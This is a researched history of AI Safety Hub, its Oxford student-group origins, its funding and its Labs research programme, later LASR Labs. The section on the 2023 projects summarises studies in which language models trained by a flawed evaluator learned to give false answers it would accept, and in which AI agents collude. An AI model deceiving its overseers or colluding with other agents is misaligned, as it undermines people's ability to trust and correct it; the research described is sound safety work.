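# AI Safety Hub: its origins in Oxford and its history before LASR Labs

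## January to September 2022: an AI safety student group at Oxford

AI Safety Hub (AISH) was a small British organisation that tried to bring more people into AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Julia Karbing started it in 2022. Its research programme, AI Safety Hub Labs, put early-career researchers into teams of three to five under a more senior researcher, according to *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* (2023). The programme has been called LASR Labs since 2024. Most of AISH's name and the idea of the Labs first appeared in a student group, OxAI Safety Hub, which began at Oxford in January 2022 and ran its own supervised research projects that summer, also under the name Labs. The group and AISH shared a web domain.

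The student group concentrated on technical AI safety, the part of the field that uses computer science and mathematics. Many early groups of this kind grew out of student societies for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Running such a group is a form of field-building, in which organisers bring people, skills and money into a research field and mostly leave the research to others. Field-builders often call the steps from first hearing of AI safety to working in it a talent pipeline.

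### Inside an AI society

The founders of OxAI Safety Hub launched it within the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society (OxAI), a general student club, rather than in an EA society. Students could join OxAI without any view on whether AI might be dangerous. According to its page at the students' union, Oxford SU, OxAI's mission is to see that AI works for everyone's benefit and that anyone can learn about it.

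The organisers thought this choice had worked. In September 2022 they posted a short report, *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. They wrote that publicity aimed at people interested in AI had reached a much larger technical audience than earlier publicity aimed at people interested in EA or in longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They also found it surprisingly easy to interest newcomers in AI safety without appealing to either idea.

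That is plausible, but the report has no attendance figures for the earlier EA outreach to compare with the new ones. The host and the advertised subject also changed at the same time, so it is hard to know which change made the difference. That same spring, Georgia Tech's EA society ran an AI safety reading course for 33 people, about 30 of whom had had no previous contact with the society. The course's publicity emphasized current deep learning research. This suggests that the subject mattered more than the host, since an EA society could also reach technical newcomers with a course on AI.

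Few people can be linked by name to these first months. Someone using the forum account Wilkin1234 answered readers on behalf of the report's authors. Catherine Brewer, an undergraduate in philosophy, politics and economics, was the group's team lead, according to Brewer's forum profile, and received a small grant for it from Open Philanthropy, later the main funder of AISH. Brewer now works for that funder, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, and its staff biography describes Brewer as a "student organizer" rather than a founder. Full-time staff who had already graduated also helped the students.

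### From a talk to a research project

The organisers' working objective was to get more and better technical people into AI safety research careers. They worked backwards from that goal to plan a sequence of activities, each more demanding for students than the one before.

The student group began by holding talks, and the *Digest Week 4 Trinity Term 2022* (2022) of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy lists what seems to have been one of them. In mid-May Robert Miles, whose YouTube channel on AI safety had over 100,000 subscribers, was to speak for an hour in the Department of Statistics on "What is AI Safety and why should I care?" The plan was a short talk and a longer question session, then free pizza and free books on AI safety. The notice doesn't name an organiser, but the date, the subject and the pizza all suggest it was the student group.

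The organisers wrote that much of the value of the talks seemed to come from the pizza socials afterwards, which they called friendly and "high-retention", meaning that people stayed. There, students could meet others their age who were thinking of working on AI safety, rather than just hear about it in a lecture and go home.

Those who wanted more could join AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading course that Richard Ngo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, first put together in January 2021. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In the usual format, four to six participants met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. Four hours a week is a lot for an Oxford student in term, so the course also showed who was committed. It covered the basics of machine learning,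 the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic, several research approaches and, at the end, careers.

The Labs came last. They were small research projects supervised by AI safety researchers already in Oxford. Wilkin1234 described them as great for students "later in the pipeline" and a lot of fun to run, and thought such projects could also show less confident students that they could contribute. Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) records a grant that Karbing obtained in June 2022 for paid internships much like the Labs.

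### Why one hour a week mattered

A Labs project took about one hour a week of the supervisor's time. The organisers said this was particularly valuable if a shortage of mentors was holding the field back.

If it was, finding another fifty keen students would do little good, because nobody would have time to teach them research and they would get stuck at the last step before a job. It would matter more how much training each hour of an expert's time could produce. A later leader of the group said students put in about five hours a week for eight weeks. If supervisors still gave an hour a week in that format, a project took eight hours of the expert's time and, for example, 160 hours from a team of four students. The students had to learn mostly from their own work and from each other, while the expert helped them choose a sensible question and stopped them from wasting a month on a bad idea.

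There is decent evidence that mentors were scarce. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to AI safety projects among other things, supported SERI MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with established ones. The fund explained that when the programme began, junior people had very few ways to try out alignment research (research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). Many of the openings were informal, and some people got theirs by cold-emailing a researcher. SERI MATS had seven mentors at the time of the grant and has generally had many more qualified applicants than places.

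The organisers wrote that the model "seems effective", both for developing students and for output. One output was *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper credits the "OxAI Safety Labs program" and names Joar Skalse as mentor. It does not say when the project began, so the project may belong to a later round than the first.

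The paper is about what happens when a system optimises a proxy, or stand-in, for what its designers want. For example, schools want children to learn but can only observe grades, and when there is enough pressure on grades, pupils start cramming or cheating, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, designers can often reward only a proxy.

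The authors gave a geometric explanation. Take any policy $\pi$, that is, any rule for choosing actions, and record how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$, counting later steps for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later steps. The expected reward is a linear function of these numbers, and the values they can take under different policies fill a solid with flat faces. The true reward and the proxy each correspond to a direction in that solid, with an angle $\theta$ between them. Moving from the interior in the proxy's direction also increases the true reward as long as $\theta$ is less than 90°. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn to follow it. After the turn, the true reward may keep rising or start to fall, and each further face brings the same risk.

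The researchers therefore proposed a stopping rule. If the designers know an upper limit for $\theta$, they can track the angle $\alpha$ between the current direction of travel and the proxy, and halt once $\alpha + \theta$ would exceed 90°, because beyond that point some true reward consistent with the limit could be falling. The researchers concede that this can sacrifice a lot of reward and that the quantities take a lot of computation. One reader objected more fundamentally that a limit on the angle assumes the proxy still resembles the goal. When a government paid for dead snakes and people started farming them, the proxy no longer resembled the goal at all.

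It would be hard to call this a student exercise, whichever side of that argument is right. But it is limited evidence about the Labs, since it is a single project, noticed because it succeeded, and the paper does not give the number of hours Skalse actually spent on it.

### What the figures can show

By September 2022 the group had held nine talks, each attended by between 24 and 73 people. In surveys, an average of 69% of the audience reported a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), though respondents may not have been representative. The reading course had 65 sign-ups in 11 cohorts, and 57% of those who signed up had a STEM background.

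This is a good reach for a group less than nine months old. Only about sixteen university groups anywhere were running substantial AI safety activities in mid-2022, rising to perhaps thirty by November. The figures also support the claim about a technical audience, at least in the sense that most attendees had technical training.

The sign-up figures are much weaker evidence of whether the group met its objective, which concerned careers. People who sign up may not finish a course, and those who finish may not get a job in the field. The nearest thing to evidence that the group changed anyone's path is that at least two participants in that summer's MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp run by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, had never come across AI safety or EA before attending the group's events in the spring. They went from no knowledge of the subject to a demanding course in it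 within months. But people with the skills for MLAB might have come across AI safety elsewhere a year later, and two people are too few to estimate how often the events had such an effect.

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, organisers at the University of British Columbia counted four or more people who, within two years, were working on AI safety because of the group, and more than fifteen who took the idea more seriously. The organisers relied on their own judgement of whether the group was the cause, and they warned other groups that their own goals had been too vague to make success easy to measure. The Oxford report came out too early for even that kind of count.

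### Second thoughts

The organisers soon backed away from parts of their report. In a footnote, they wrote that they were reconsidering the objective of getting more technical people into safety research and did not necessarily endorse it. In a later note at the top, they said they no longer stood behind everything in the post and had changed their objectives and thinking significantly. The post had summarised a longer public document with their full reasoning and recommendations, which they then made private. When a reader pointed out that the link no longer worked, Wilkin1234 confirmed the decision and offered an email address.

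They did not say which parts they had dropped. They may have come to see the word "technical" as too narrow, but this is a guess based on the team's later name, OxAI Safety and Governance, which it used before leaving the AI society in summer 2024 and becoming OAISI. They did publish a more specific worry about the choice they were proudest of, which was that recruiting people "interested in AI" was getting them an audience who thought too much alike.

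A later leader of the group was harsher, in an essay about the mistakes of a year in charge. EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty Week (2025)* (2025), a list of posts from an event that encourages people to publish unpolished drafts, dates the essay to 26 February 2025 and gives the author as "cb". The essay describes a year after the group's first, because cb took over an existing plan. The group was still part of the AI society, so that year probably fell between autumn 2022 and summer 2024. cb wrote from memory, had not shown the essay to the other organisers, and thought they might disagree completely.

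The talks took a great deal of effort, and cb did not think they were worth it, since most of the keenest members were happy to come to socials without a talk beforehand. In cb's view, two or three talks would have been enough as an introduction, followed by more socials. The first organisers had noticed the same thing about the socials but drew a milder conclusion. If cb is right, the attendance figures for those nine talks are for the part of the programme that the group could most easily have cut.

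cb had also kept the previous year's plan without much scrutiny, partly on the assumption that cleverer people had already thought it through. Talks, socials, reading groups and Labs all carried on. Yet the people who devised that plan were having doubts about its purpose by September 2022. The group collected feedback and numbers, but never settled in advance what result would make it drop an activity, so a vague dissatisfaction went on for months without changing anything.

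The two accounts conflict on where planning should start. The first organisers recommended starting from an objective and working backwards, even while they were reconsidering their own. cb had done a lot of this and came to regret it, because the plan suited an imaginary ideal organiser, while the real ones were overstretched and did many things only passably. cb thought it would have been better to start with what the team was good at and liked doing, which for cb meant reading groups and research sprints rather than logistics. The two approaches can be combined, but a student team with a few spare hours a week probably needs cb's advice more.

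The group struggled to find new leaders because it had succeeded in its aim of gathering bright technical students who wanted to do research. Hardly anyone wanted to book rooms and put up posters, since research seemed cooler and carried more status. cb took the job largely because nobody else seemed willing to, but was still, by cb's own estimate, among the best candidates. The next handover went very well, which cb put down to luck.

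## The founding of AI Safety Hub and its place among similar efforts, 2022 to 2023

Hardly any of the Oxford students wanted to organise when they could do research instead, but Julia Karbing had already chosen organising. After an undergraduate degree in philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, Karbing ran Effective Altruism Oxford for a year. In 2022 Karbing won a Century Fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a two-year award for people early in their careers who wanted to work on problems that could shape the long-term future. In its note on Karbing, Open Philanthropy described AI Safety Hub, then just starting, as "a team focusing on AI Safety movement building".

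### Backing a person

AISH began as one fellow's project, and the terms of the fellowship explain much about it. In the 2023 round, Open Philanthropy offered fellows at least $100,000 a year, another $10,000 a year for personal development and productivity, and travel to conferences. Fellows who wanted to start an organisation could also get seed money, including pay for up to five full-time-equivalent collaborators, along with legal and tax advice and faster decisions on later funding requests. Karbing's terms a year earlier were probably similar.

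The selectors cared more about the applicant than the plan. Applicants had to give only a "non-committal sketch" of what they might do, and nobody would hold them to it. The funder expected plans to change a lot.

This makes some sense in a young field. In mid-2022 nobody knew much about which kinds of field-building worked, so a capable person with two years and the freedom to change course might do better than someone tied to a plan. But it also makes success hard to judge, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a fellow who drops one activity for another has learned something or just drifted. Karbing seems, roughly, to have moved AISH from general movement building towards a single research programme, which would not have broken any promise to the funder.

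The funder closed the fellowship to applications on 14 September 2023 because its staff had come to think that shorter grants, or grants tied to specific activities, were better in almost all cases. They still wanted to support people early in their careers, and they did not judge any particular fellow when explaining the decision.

Karbing was one of eight fellows in 2022, five of whom planned to find, train or organise people rather than do research themselves. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, a co-founder of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), was working on university programmes in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Olivia Jimenez had been recruiting at technical universities and had organised alignment workshops and a $25,000 research contest. Open Philanthropy gave the cohort $1,889,027 over two years. This covered seven of the fellows, at an average of about $270,000 each, and the Atlas Fellowship,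 a scholarship programme for talented teenagers, paid for the eighth.

### A quarter of a million dollars

The fellowship supported Karbing. Open Philanthropy funded AISH itself with two grants in September 2022, totaling $203,959, to cover initial development costs and hire several contractors for AI safety projects. It gave a further £37,359 ($47,359 by its own conversion) for the Labs, bringing the total to $251,318.

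The total may be a few thousand dollars too high. The Labs grant is usually dated to November 2022, although the funder's notice says only that it followed the September support. The pound traded between about $1.12 and $1.21 that month, but the grant's pound and dollar figures imply a rate of about $1.27. The two figures also differ only in their first digit, which would be quite a coincidence. A later payment could explain the rate but not the matching digits, so someone may have mistyped one of the figures. If the pound figure is right, the grant was worth about $42,000 to $45,000 that November. Larger figures have also circulated, $235,000 for start-up costs and $63,839 for the Labs, perhaps because the funder first recorded what it had approved and later corrected this to what it paid.

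On any of these figures, most of the money went on starting the organisation, and only about a fifth on the programme it is now remembered for. According to *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023*, the 2023 programme was unpaid because of "funding constraints". This is plausible, because if the Labs grant paid for that summer, splitting all of it among the 22 participants would have given each about $2,150 for twelve weeks and left nothing to pay anyone to run the programme.

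Karbing's fellowship was in addition to the organisation's funding. At the 2023 rate, the basic award would have been at least $200,000 over two years, so the funder may have spent nearly as much on the founder as on the organisation.

### What AISH was for

Open Philanthropy's notice of the start-up grants described AISH as a new organisation that would "work on movement building in the AI safety field". Movement building could mean almost any activity that brings people into the field, such as talks, retreats, courses or career advice. The hiring of contractors for unnamed "projects" adds little detail.

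AISH staff later gave a more specific account, writing in *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* that the original motivation for the Labs was "to empower people to start working on AI safety research". They were describing one programme after it had gone well, so this may not be quite how Karbing would have explained the whole organisation in the summer of 2022. The aim was modest enough for a small team to meet, because someone new to AI safety research can start within twelve weeks, while it takes years to see whether they make a career of it.

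Karbing may well have shared the student group's objective of getting more and better technical people into AI safety careers, but the students wrote it for their own group and were already having doubts about it in the month that AISH received its start-up money. Neither AISH's account of the Labs nor the funder's notices mention a plan to build a talent pipeline for Britain. AISH was British, but it also offered help to people starting groups at universities elsewhere.

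### Two hubs in Oxford

AISH's name is the student group's name without the "Ox", and the two shared a web domain. By mid-2022, before AISH had any grants of its own, full-time staff who had already graduated were helping the students. Karbing is an obvious candidate for one of these staff. Karbing knew Oxford's student organisers, had probably held the fellowship since June, and that same month won the Long-Term Future Fund's grant for paid internships. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and nobody seems to have publicly named the graduate staff.

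Joar Skalse, who mentored the student group's project on Goodhart's law, also supervised one of AISH's teams in 2023.

The funding suggests more distance between the student group and AISH. Open Philanthropy gave £10,540, about $11,622, to Catherine Brewer for the student group, separately from its grants to AISH. The reported date of October 2022 fits the exchange rate in this case, because the pound was worth about $1.10 early that month. Open Philanthropy filed this grant under growing the EA community, although the students had deliberately kept EA out of their publicity, and filed AISH's grants under risks from advanced AI.

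The separate grant may suggest that AISH was not simply the group's parent organisation, since Open Philanthropy had begun to support AISH a month earlier and could have sent the money through it. But Open Philanthropy also had a standard scheme for paying student organisers, and Brewer may just have applied through that. Brewer did not join Open Philanthropy's staff until July 2024, according to its *Catherine Brewer*.

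The student group kept running its own Labs after its first year, as its later leader cb recalled, so AISH seems to have copied the format rather than taken it over. Perhaps most likely, people around the student group set up AISH to do full-time, and for more than one university, what they had been doing in Oxford. By 2023 AISH's supervisors included Francis Rhys Ward, a PhD student who had directed the AI safety reading group at Imperial College London. It is unknown whether AISH had any authority over the Oxford group, or whether the students had any say in AISH.

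### Between a reading course and SERI MATS

In 2022, newcomers to AI safety usually started with a reading course. AISH had little reason to offer another because EA Cambridge, the University of Cambridge's EA group, already ran AGISF online for people anywhere. A student organiser with no time to lead discussions could spend a couple of hours advertising the online version to computer scientists. BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that later ran the course, received about $2 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2022, roughly eight times AISH's total.

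The next step after the course was much harder. In *Announcing the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates (2022) listed the programmes that gave would-be researchers mentors, money and project ideas. They included SERI MATS, MLAB, summer programmes at Stanford, at Cambridge and in Switzerland, and AI Safety Camp, in which small teams work on a research project part-time, mostly online. The Labs were a programme of this kind and most resembled AI Safety Camp.

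SERI MATS was by far the largest programme in the group. Three grants totalling $1,538,000 supported its third cohort in November 2022, according to *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, a notice from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. That is more than thirty times the Labs grant, which probably came in the same month. Scholars received talks, workshops and research mentorship, and joined an in-person community of alignment researchers.

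AISH was not the only such effort in Britain, so any case for the Labs has to rest on something other than location. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* records a grant of $457,380 in October 2022 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, to help run the programme.

The best argument for the Labs is probably that they were cheap and came earlier in a person's career. SERI MATS was oversubscribed, and someone who had read about alignment for eight weeks would struggle to compete with applicants who had already written a paper. The Labs gave that person a chance to write a first paper. But they were cheap partly because participants were unpaid. Twelve weeks without pay is much easier for people with savings or family in London, so a programme meant to find overlooked talent will miss some of it. Participants could work part-time, which helps a bit.

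### Help for other organisers

AISH also offered support to organisers of AI safety groups at universities and technical workplaces, which would have set it apart from all these programmes. In mid-2022, a guide to starting university groups urged readers to fill in a form for this support. It recommended the form even to those who felt they could manage alone, so that AISH could put them in touch with other organisers and send them useful material. If the form was in the guide from the beginning, AISH was offering help some months before its first grant, but the author revised the guide at least twice and may have added the form later.

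The reasoning behind such a service is good. Nearly half of the people who took Georgia Tech's reading course planned to work in AI safety afterwards. The organisers made this count themselves, and the plans may not have led to jobs, but the course had needed little more than discussion leaders, free books and access to university mailing lists. There were more than eighty university EA groups, but few university groups were then doing anything comparable. Helping another university to copy the course might therefore achieve more than adding another event at Oxford.

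Experienced advisers could also prevent mistakes. Clumsy publicity might make AI safety sound absurd to the students a group wanted to attract. Worse, students who heard mostly about how powerful AI would become might decide to build it. The guide recommended starting small and asking someone for feedback before giving a talk or emailing a whole university, but a new organiser with no contacts would have had nobody to ask.

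The number of active groups nearly doubled by that November, but AISH can take little credit for this because it had received its start-up money only about two months earlier.

### Other hubs

Several other bodies had confusingly similar names. The closest to AISH in method was the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which Vael Gates started in July 2022 while a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Gates noticed that people who wanted to do AI safety research could apply to many programmes for guidance, but people who wanted to do field-building had to invent their own projects and find their own collaborators. Gates therefore hired contractors for specific projects and mentored them, paying about $60,000 to $80,000 a year. At those rates, all of AISH's start-up grants would have paid for about three people for a year.

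The two hubs in effect disagreed about whom to recruit. Gates had interviewed 97 AI researchers about safety and wanted to reach more people at PhD level and above, whom other field-builders were neglecting. These researchers already have the skills, but they are less willing than students to change careers, and Gates thought that approaching them badly could do more damage. AISH chose students and early-career researchers, which made sense for a founder with Karbing's background, though it meant waiting longer for recruits to become useful.

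Gates's hub stopped hiring on 12 November 2022, the day after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, and closed the following February. Gates (2023) explained in *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub* that its money had come from the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's philanthropic arm. AISH, which had a different funder, stayed open.

Two British hubs were local communities. The organisers of Cambridge AI Safety Hub call it a network of students and professionals in the city. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh (AISHED) helps its members gain skills, discuss AI safety and do research. Apart from the name, there is no sign that either was a branch of AISH.

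### The view from December 2023

AISH had probably not become the main source of help for university groups, since people planning a similar service would then have been expected to know about it. In *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support*, a plan set out on 20 December for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups around the world, Agustín Covarrubias (2023) wrote of a "lack of established group support initiatives" in AI safety. CEA had stepped in for this reason, and for two semesters it had been pairing AI safety organisers with experienced mentors, which is close to what AISH had offered in 2022.

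Covarrubias named nine organisations that were helping to coordinate the talent pipeline, including BlueDot Impact and MATS, and a couple of dozen more whose support or advice the new project would need. AISH was not among them. The simplest explanation is that its work with groups had stayed small, or had stopped by summer 2023, when the team was occupied with the Labs.

The omission could also have innocent explanations. Covarrubias was arguing for a new project and had some reason to stress the gap it would fill. The word "established" does not rule out a small service that never became well known, and phone calls and introductions leave few records. The plan was to begin by working with the groups at Harvard, Stanford and MIT, so an American focus might explain part of the omission, but Covarrubias did include LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London.

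Covarrubias also left out the Labs, which is a stronger reason for caution. The plan's pipeline included research programmes for newcomers, and AISH had just finished running one, with five teams and several accepted workshop papers. Covarrubias may have missed it or thought it too minor to mention, so AISH's absence from the list is weak evidence about how many organisers it had helped.

CEA went ahead with the project, and in spring 2024 it advertised for a second co-founder to join Covarrubias in turning it into an independent organisation, which became Kairos. A note added to the 2022 guide in August 2025 directs organisers to Kairos for support, though the guide still includes the invitation to fill in AISH's form a few paragraphs above the note.

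## The Labs research programme and its renaming as LASR Labs, 2023 to 2024

Few public records remain of AISH's help for organisers, but its summer 2023 research programme led to papers that anyone can still read. The 22 participants worked in five teams, following the pattern of the Oxford students' smaller projects in 2022.

### Twelve weeks to write a paper

Over the 12 unpaid weeks, a supervisor guided each team's research while AI Safety Hub managed the project. The goal was a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) in the style of a machine-learning conference or workshop. Participants rated the projects on offer, and according to LASR Labs, everyone got one of their favourites.

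A full-time participant could work about 480 hours, compared with roughly 40 for a student in the Oxford version. That was enough time to run an experiment, find that it didn't work and run a better one. Because each team was aiming to write a paper, it had to choose a question it could answer by the end of the summer, and the paper gave its members something to show employers. But questions that can be answered and published quickly aren't always the ones that matter most for safety.

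AISH named the supervisors and all the participants, but not the people who ran the programme. One of the teams thanked "the organizers of AI Safety Hub Labs" in its paper without naming them. Charlie Griffin posted AISH's account of the five projects on 8 November 2023, according to *Charlie Griffin*, a list of Griffin's forum posts. Griffin was not among the 22 participants but co-authored two of the teams' papers, one of which lists AISH and Oxford as Griffin's affiliations. These details suggest that Griffin probably helped to run the programme. The same list includes a post on Goodhart's law, the subject of the student group's best-known project, so Griffin is another link between the two hubs.

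It is also unknown where the teams worked. The programme later used a shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). LISA opened in September 2023, according to Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who helped to found it. That was too late for most of a summer programme. One participant was at Columbia University in New York, so some of the work may have been remote.

### Deception, collusion, truth and shortcuts

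Francis Rhys Ward's team studied whether language models can deceive. Deception by a model is hard to define because people disagree about whether models believe anything. The team trained models with rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes, and the models learned to give false answers that the evaluator would accept, including some that they did not believe in the team's technical sense. Larger models learned this from fewer evaluator mistakes and limited their lies more closely to the cases that the evaluator got wrong.

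Lewis Hammond's team worked on collusion, in which several AI agents benefit together at the expense of others, as companies do when they fix prices. The team defined collusion formally and proposed three changes that provably reduce it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. In April 2026, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* raised the difficulty that the definition relies on knowing every agent's incentives exactly.

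Nandi Schoots's team examined contrast-consistent search, a method of finding where a language model represents truth by comparing its internal activity on pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) reported in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that a new formula for the search averaged about 76% accuracy, against 71% for the original and 64% for directions chosen at random. But they needed labelled answers to tune the formula, and the original method's main attraction was that it didn't need any.

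Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea's team tested whether a model learns to use the feature its trainers intend or an easier one that also fits the training data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the model GPT-2 earned reward for continuing a film review positively if the rating at the top was above 6 out of 10, and negatively otherwise. In training, the word "review" usually appeared beside the high ratings, so the model could also earn reward by looking for the word. Across the experiments, the harder the intended feature was to detect, the more counterexamples a model needed before it stopped relying on the shortcut. Counterexamples had to make up about 5% of the training data for the ratings task, and 50% for a task that depended on counting spaces.

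A reader of AISH's account found this last result encouraging, because language models learn a lot about human values before anyone trains them to pursue goals, and so might adopt those values rather than something worse. The result supports this only if models can detect human values more easily than the available shortcuts, such as whatever pleases the person giving the rewards. Ward's team had found models learning that sort of shortcut.

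GPT-2 dates from 2019 and was already old when Cirstea's team used it. The largest version they tried had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the team said it was unclear whether the results would carry over to larger models. The experiments are best read as early tests of methods, and they provide little evidence about how the far more capable systems of 2026 behave. The remaining project is less affected by its age because it relies on proofs, which date less quickly.

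### Tasks that a reward cannot express

Joar Skalse's team compared 17 ways of stating a task for a learning agent. The usual way is a reward function $R$, which gives the agent a number after each step. The number depends only on the state $s_t$ the agent was in, the action $a_t$ it took and the state it reached. The designer then prefers whichever policy $\pi$ has the highest expected total, with later steps counting for less as before:

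$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

This covers many tasks, but not all. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes one exception, the task of making something happen with at least a certain probability while being indifferent to any higher probability.

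For example, suppose a railway wants a robot inspector to check each passenger's ticket with a probability of at least 10%, and doesn't care how far above 10% it goes. The robot meets one passenger and checks the ticket with probability $p$. If the designer gives a reward of $c$ for checking and $n$ for not checking, the expected reward is

$$J(p) = pc + (1-p)n = n + p(c-n)$$

The railway is indifferent between checking 10% and 50% of the time, so these must score the same, which is possible only if $c = n$. But then never checking anyone also scores the same, and the railway does care about that. If $c$ is larger than $n$, the robot will check everybody. No choice of the two numbers works, because the expected reward changes at a constant rate with $p$, unlike the railway's preferences.

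The designer can get round this by giving a reward of 1 for each check and 0 otherwise, so that the expected reward is $p$, and then applying another function that counts anything of at least 0.1 as a success and anything lower as a failure. This expresses the task exactly, but it may be a poor way to teach it. A robot that checks 9% of passengers scores no better than one that never checks, so it gets no signal that it is close.

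The team called one method at least as expressive as another if it could produce every ranking of policies that the other could, in every environment. They determined whether this held for each of the 289 ordered pairs of methods. They concluded that no method was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques, and found five that could each express a task the other four could not. This last finding contradicts AISH's summary, which described the result as a "total preorder", meaning that for any two methods at least one could do everything the other could.

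The result matters for safety because many systems learn their reward from people's judgements, and most methods for learning it assume that some ordinary reward function describes what people want. If no such function exists, more feedback won't produce one. The team looked only at whether a method could express a task exactly, and an approximate reward might still be good enough.

It is also debatable whether a sensible person would have such goals. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms of rationality acts as if maximising the expected value of some score for each outcome. The railway's preferences break these axioms, so a defender of ordinary rewards could say that the railway has described its goal badly, and that it really wants people to buy tickets and could reward the robot for that. But whether people buy tickets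 depends on how often they expect a check, which depends on the robot's whole policy rather than on any one step. Subramani and colleagues left open whether such goals are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict.

### Three papers, then four

When AISH published its account in November 2023, workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had accepted papers from three of the five teams (Hammond's, Schoots's and Cirstea's). The other two papers were under review. By April 2024, four teams had had papers accepted at NeurIPS workshops or at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

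These figures are consistent, because one of the two papers under review could have been accepted in the five months between them. It was probably the paper by Skalse's team, since ICLR is first mentioned with the new total and that paper was finished by October 2023, in time for ICLR 2024. The student group's paper on Goodhart's law also went to ICLR that year, but it was not one of AISH's five projects.

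Four out of five is a good result for people who were mostly new to the field and had 12 weeks. Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference and are partly meant for discussing unfinished work, so acceptance means that reviewers found a paper worth discussing, not that its findings are right.

By April 2024, three of the 22 participants were working at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and another had joined the OpenAI team that evaluates models for dangerous capabilities. Several others were still working with their supervisors or doing AI safety research in their PhDs.

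Nobody knows whether the participants would have had these careers without the Labs. People who win a place on a research programme and can give up a summer for it without pay are likely to be able, keen and reasonably secure financially, and such people often find good jobs anyway. The participants were also lucky to finish just as the British government's institute, launched in November 2023, was looking for technical staff.

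A fairer test would compare the participants with applicants who only just missed a place. AISH does not seem to have published how many people applied or what happened to those it turned down. With only 22 participants, even a careful comparison could miss a fairly large effect. The figures also come from an advertisement for the next round, so they may have been chosen to highlight the best outcomes.

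There are still signs that the route could work. Felix Hofstätter, a participant in Ward's team in 2023, has since supervised a LASR Labs team while at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. If mentors are scarce, turning a participant into a supervisor within a few years is useful, although this is one case and Hofstätter might have become a supervisor without the programme.

### A new name and a London office

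On 9 April 2024 the programme advertised its next round as London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs". It had dropped the part-time option, and participants would work full-time at LISA from 1 July to 20 September, in teams of four, alongside organisations such as Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact. To develop "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth working on, they would spend the first week learning about and criticising roughly a dozen possible projects before joining a team. This partly addressed the worry about quick, publishable questions.

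The announcement offered travel expenses and free lunch and dinner on weekdays, but did not mention a stipend. In October, *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs* (Robertson, 2024) advertised a 13-week round with a stipend of £11,000. Open Philanthropy gave LASR Labs £230,010, about six times its grant for AISH's Labs. That would cover 20 stipends of £11,000 and leave about £10,000 for everything else.

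The stipend made the programme easier to afford, but LASR Labs was also meant for people closer to a job in AI safety than AISH's version had been. It was looking for people who hoped to join a technical safety team within a year, and in its October notice it asked for about two years of experience in a relevant postgraduate programme or industry job. Joe Hardie, who helps to direct the organisation that now runs LASR Labs, later told the field-builder Gergő Gaspar that one round had attracted about 500 applications. A few undergraduates still got in, but most beginners probably had little chance.

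In the same interview, Hardie described the Impact Research Groups, a programme closer to what the Oxford students had started with. It puts London students, mostly undergraduates, into small groups with a mentor for a few hours a week over eight weeks. Its subjects include AI safety, animal welfare and global health.

### Arcadia Impact and the end of AISH

Hardie's organisation, Arcadia Impact, developed alongside AISH and had the same main funder. Hardie had started an EA group at the University of Sussex and then joined a few others who wanted to support student groups in London full-time. According to Companies House's *Company Overview for ARCADIA IMPACT CIC (14362810)*, Hardie became a director in September 2022, the month of AISH's start-up grants, and Erin Robertson became one in November. Robertson had run the EA group at the University of Bristol while studying maths and philosophy.

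Arcadia Impact was known as London EA Hub until it announced its new name around January 2024. It then listed its projects as a shared office, support for EA groups at four London universities, and Safe AI London, which ran reading groups and other events on AI safety. It did not list the Labs, and it had no official connection with LISA. It was also hiring a head of AI safety, whose duties would include designing programmes for more advanced students.

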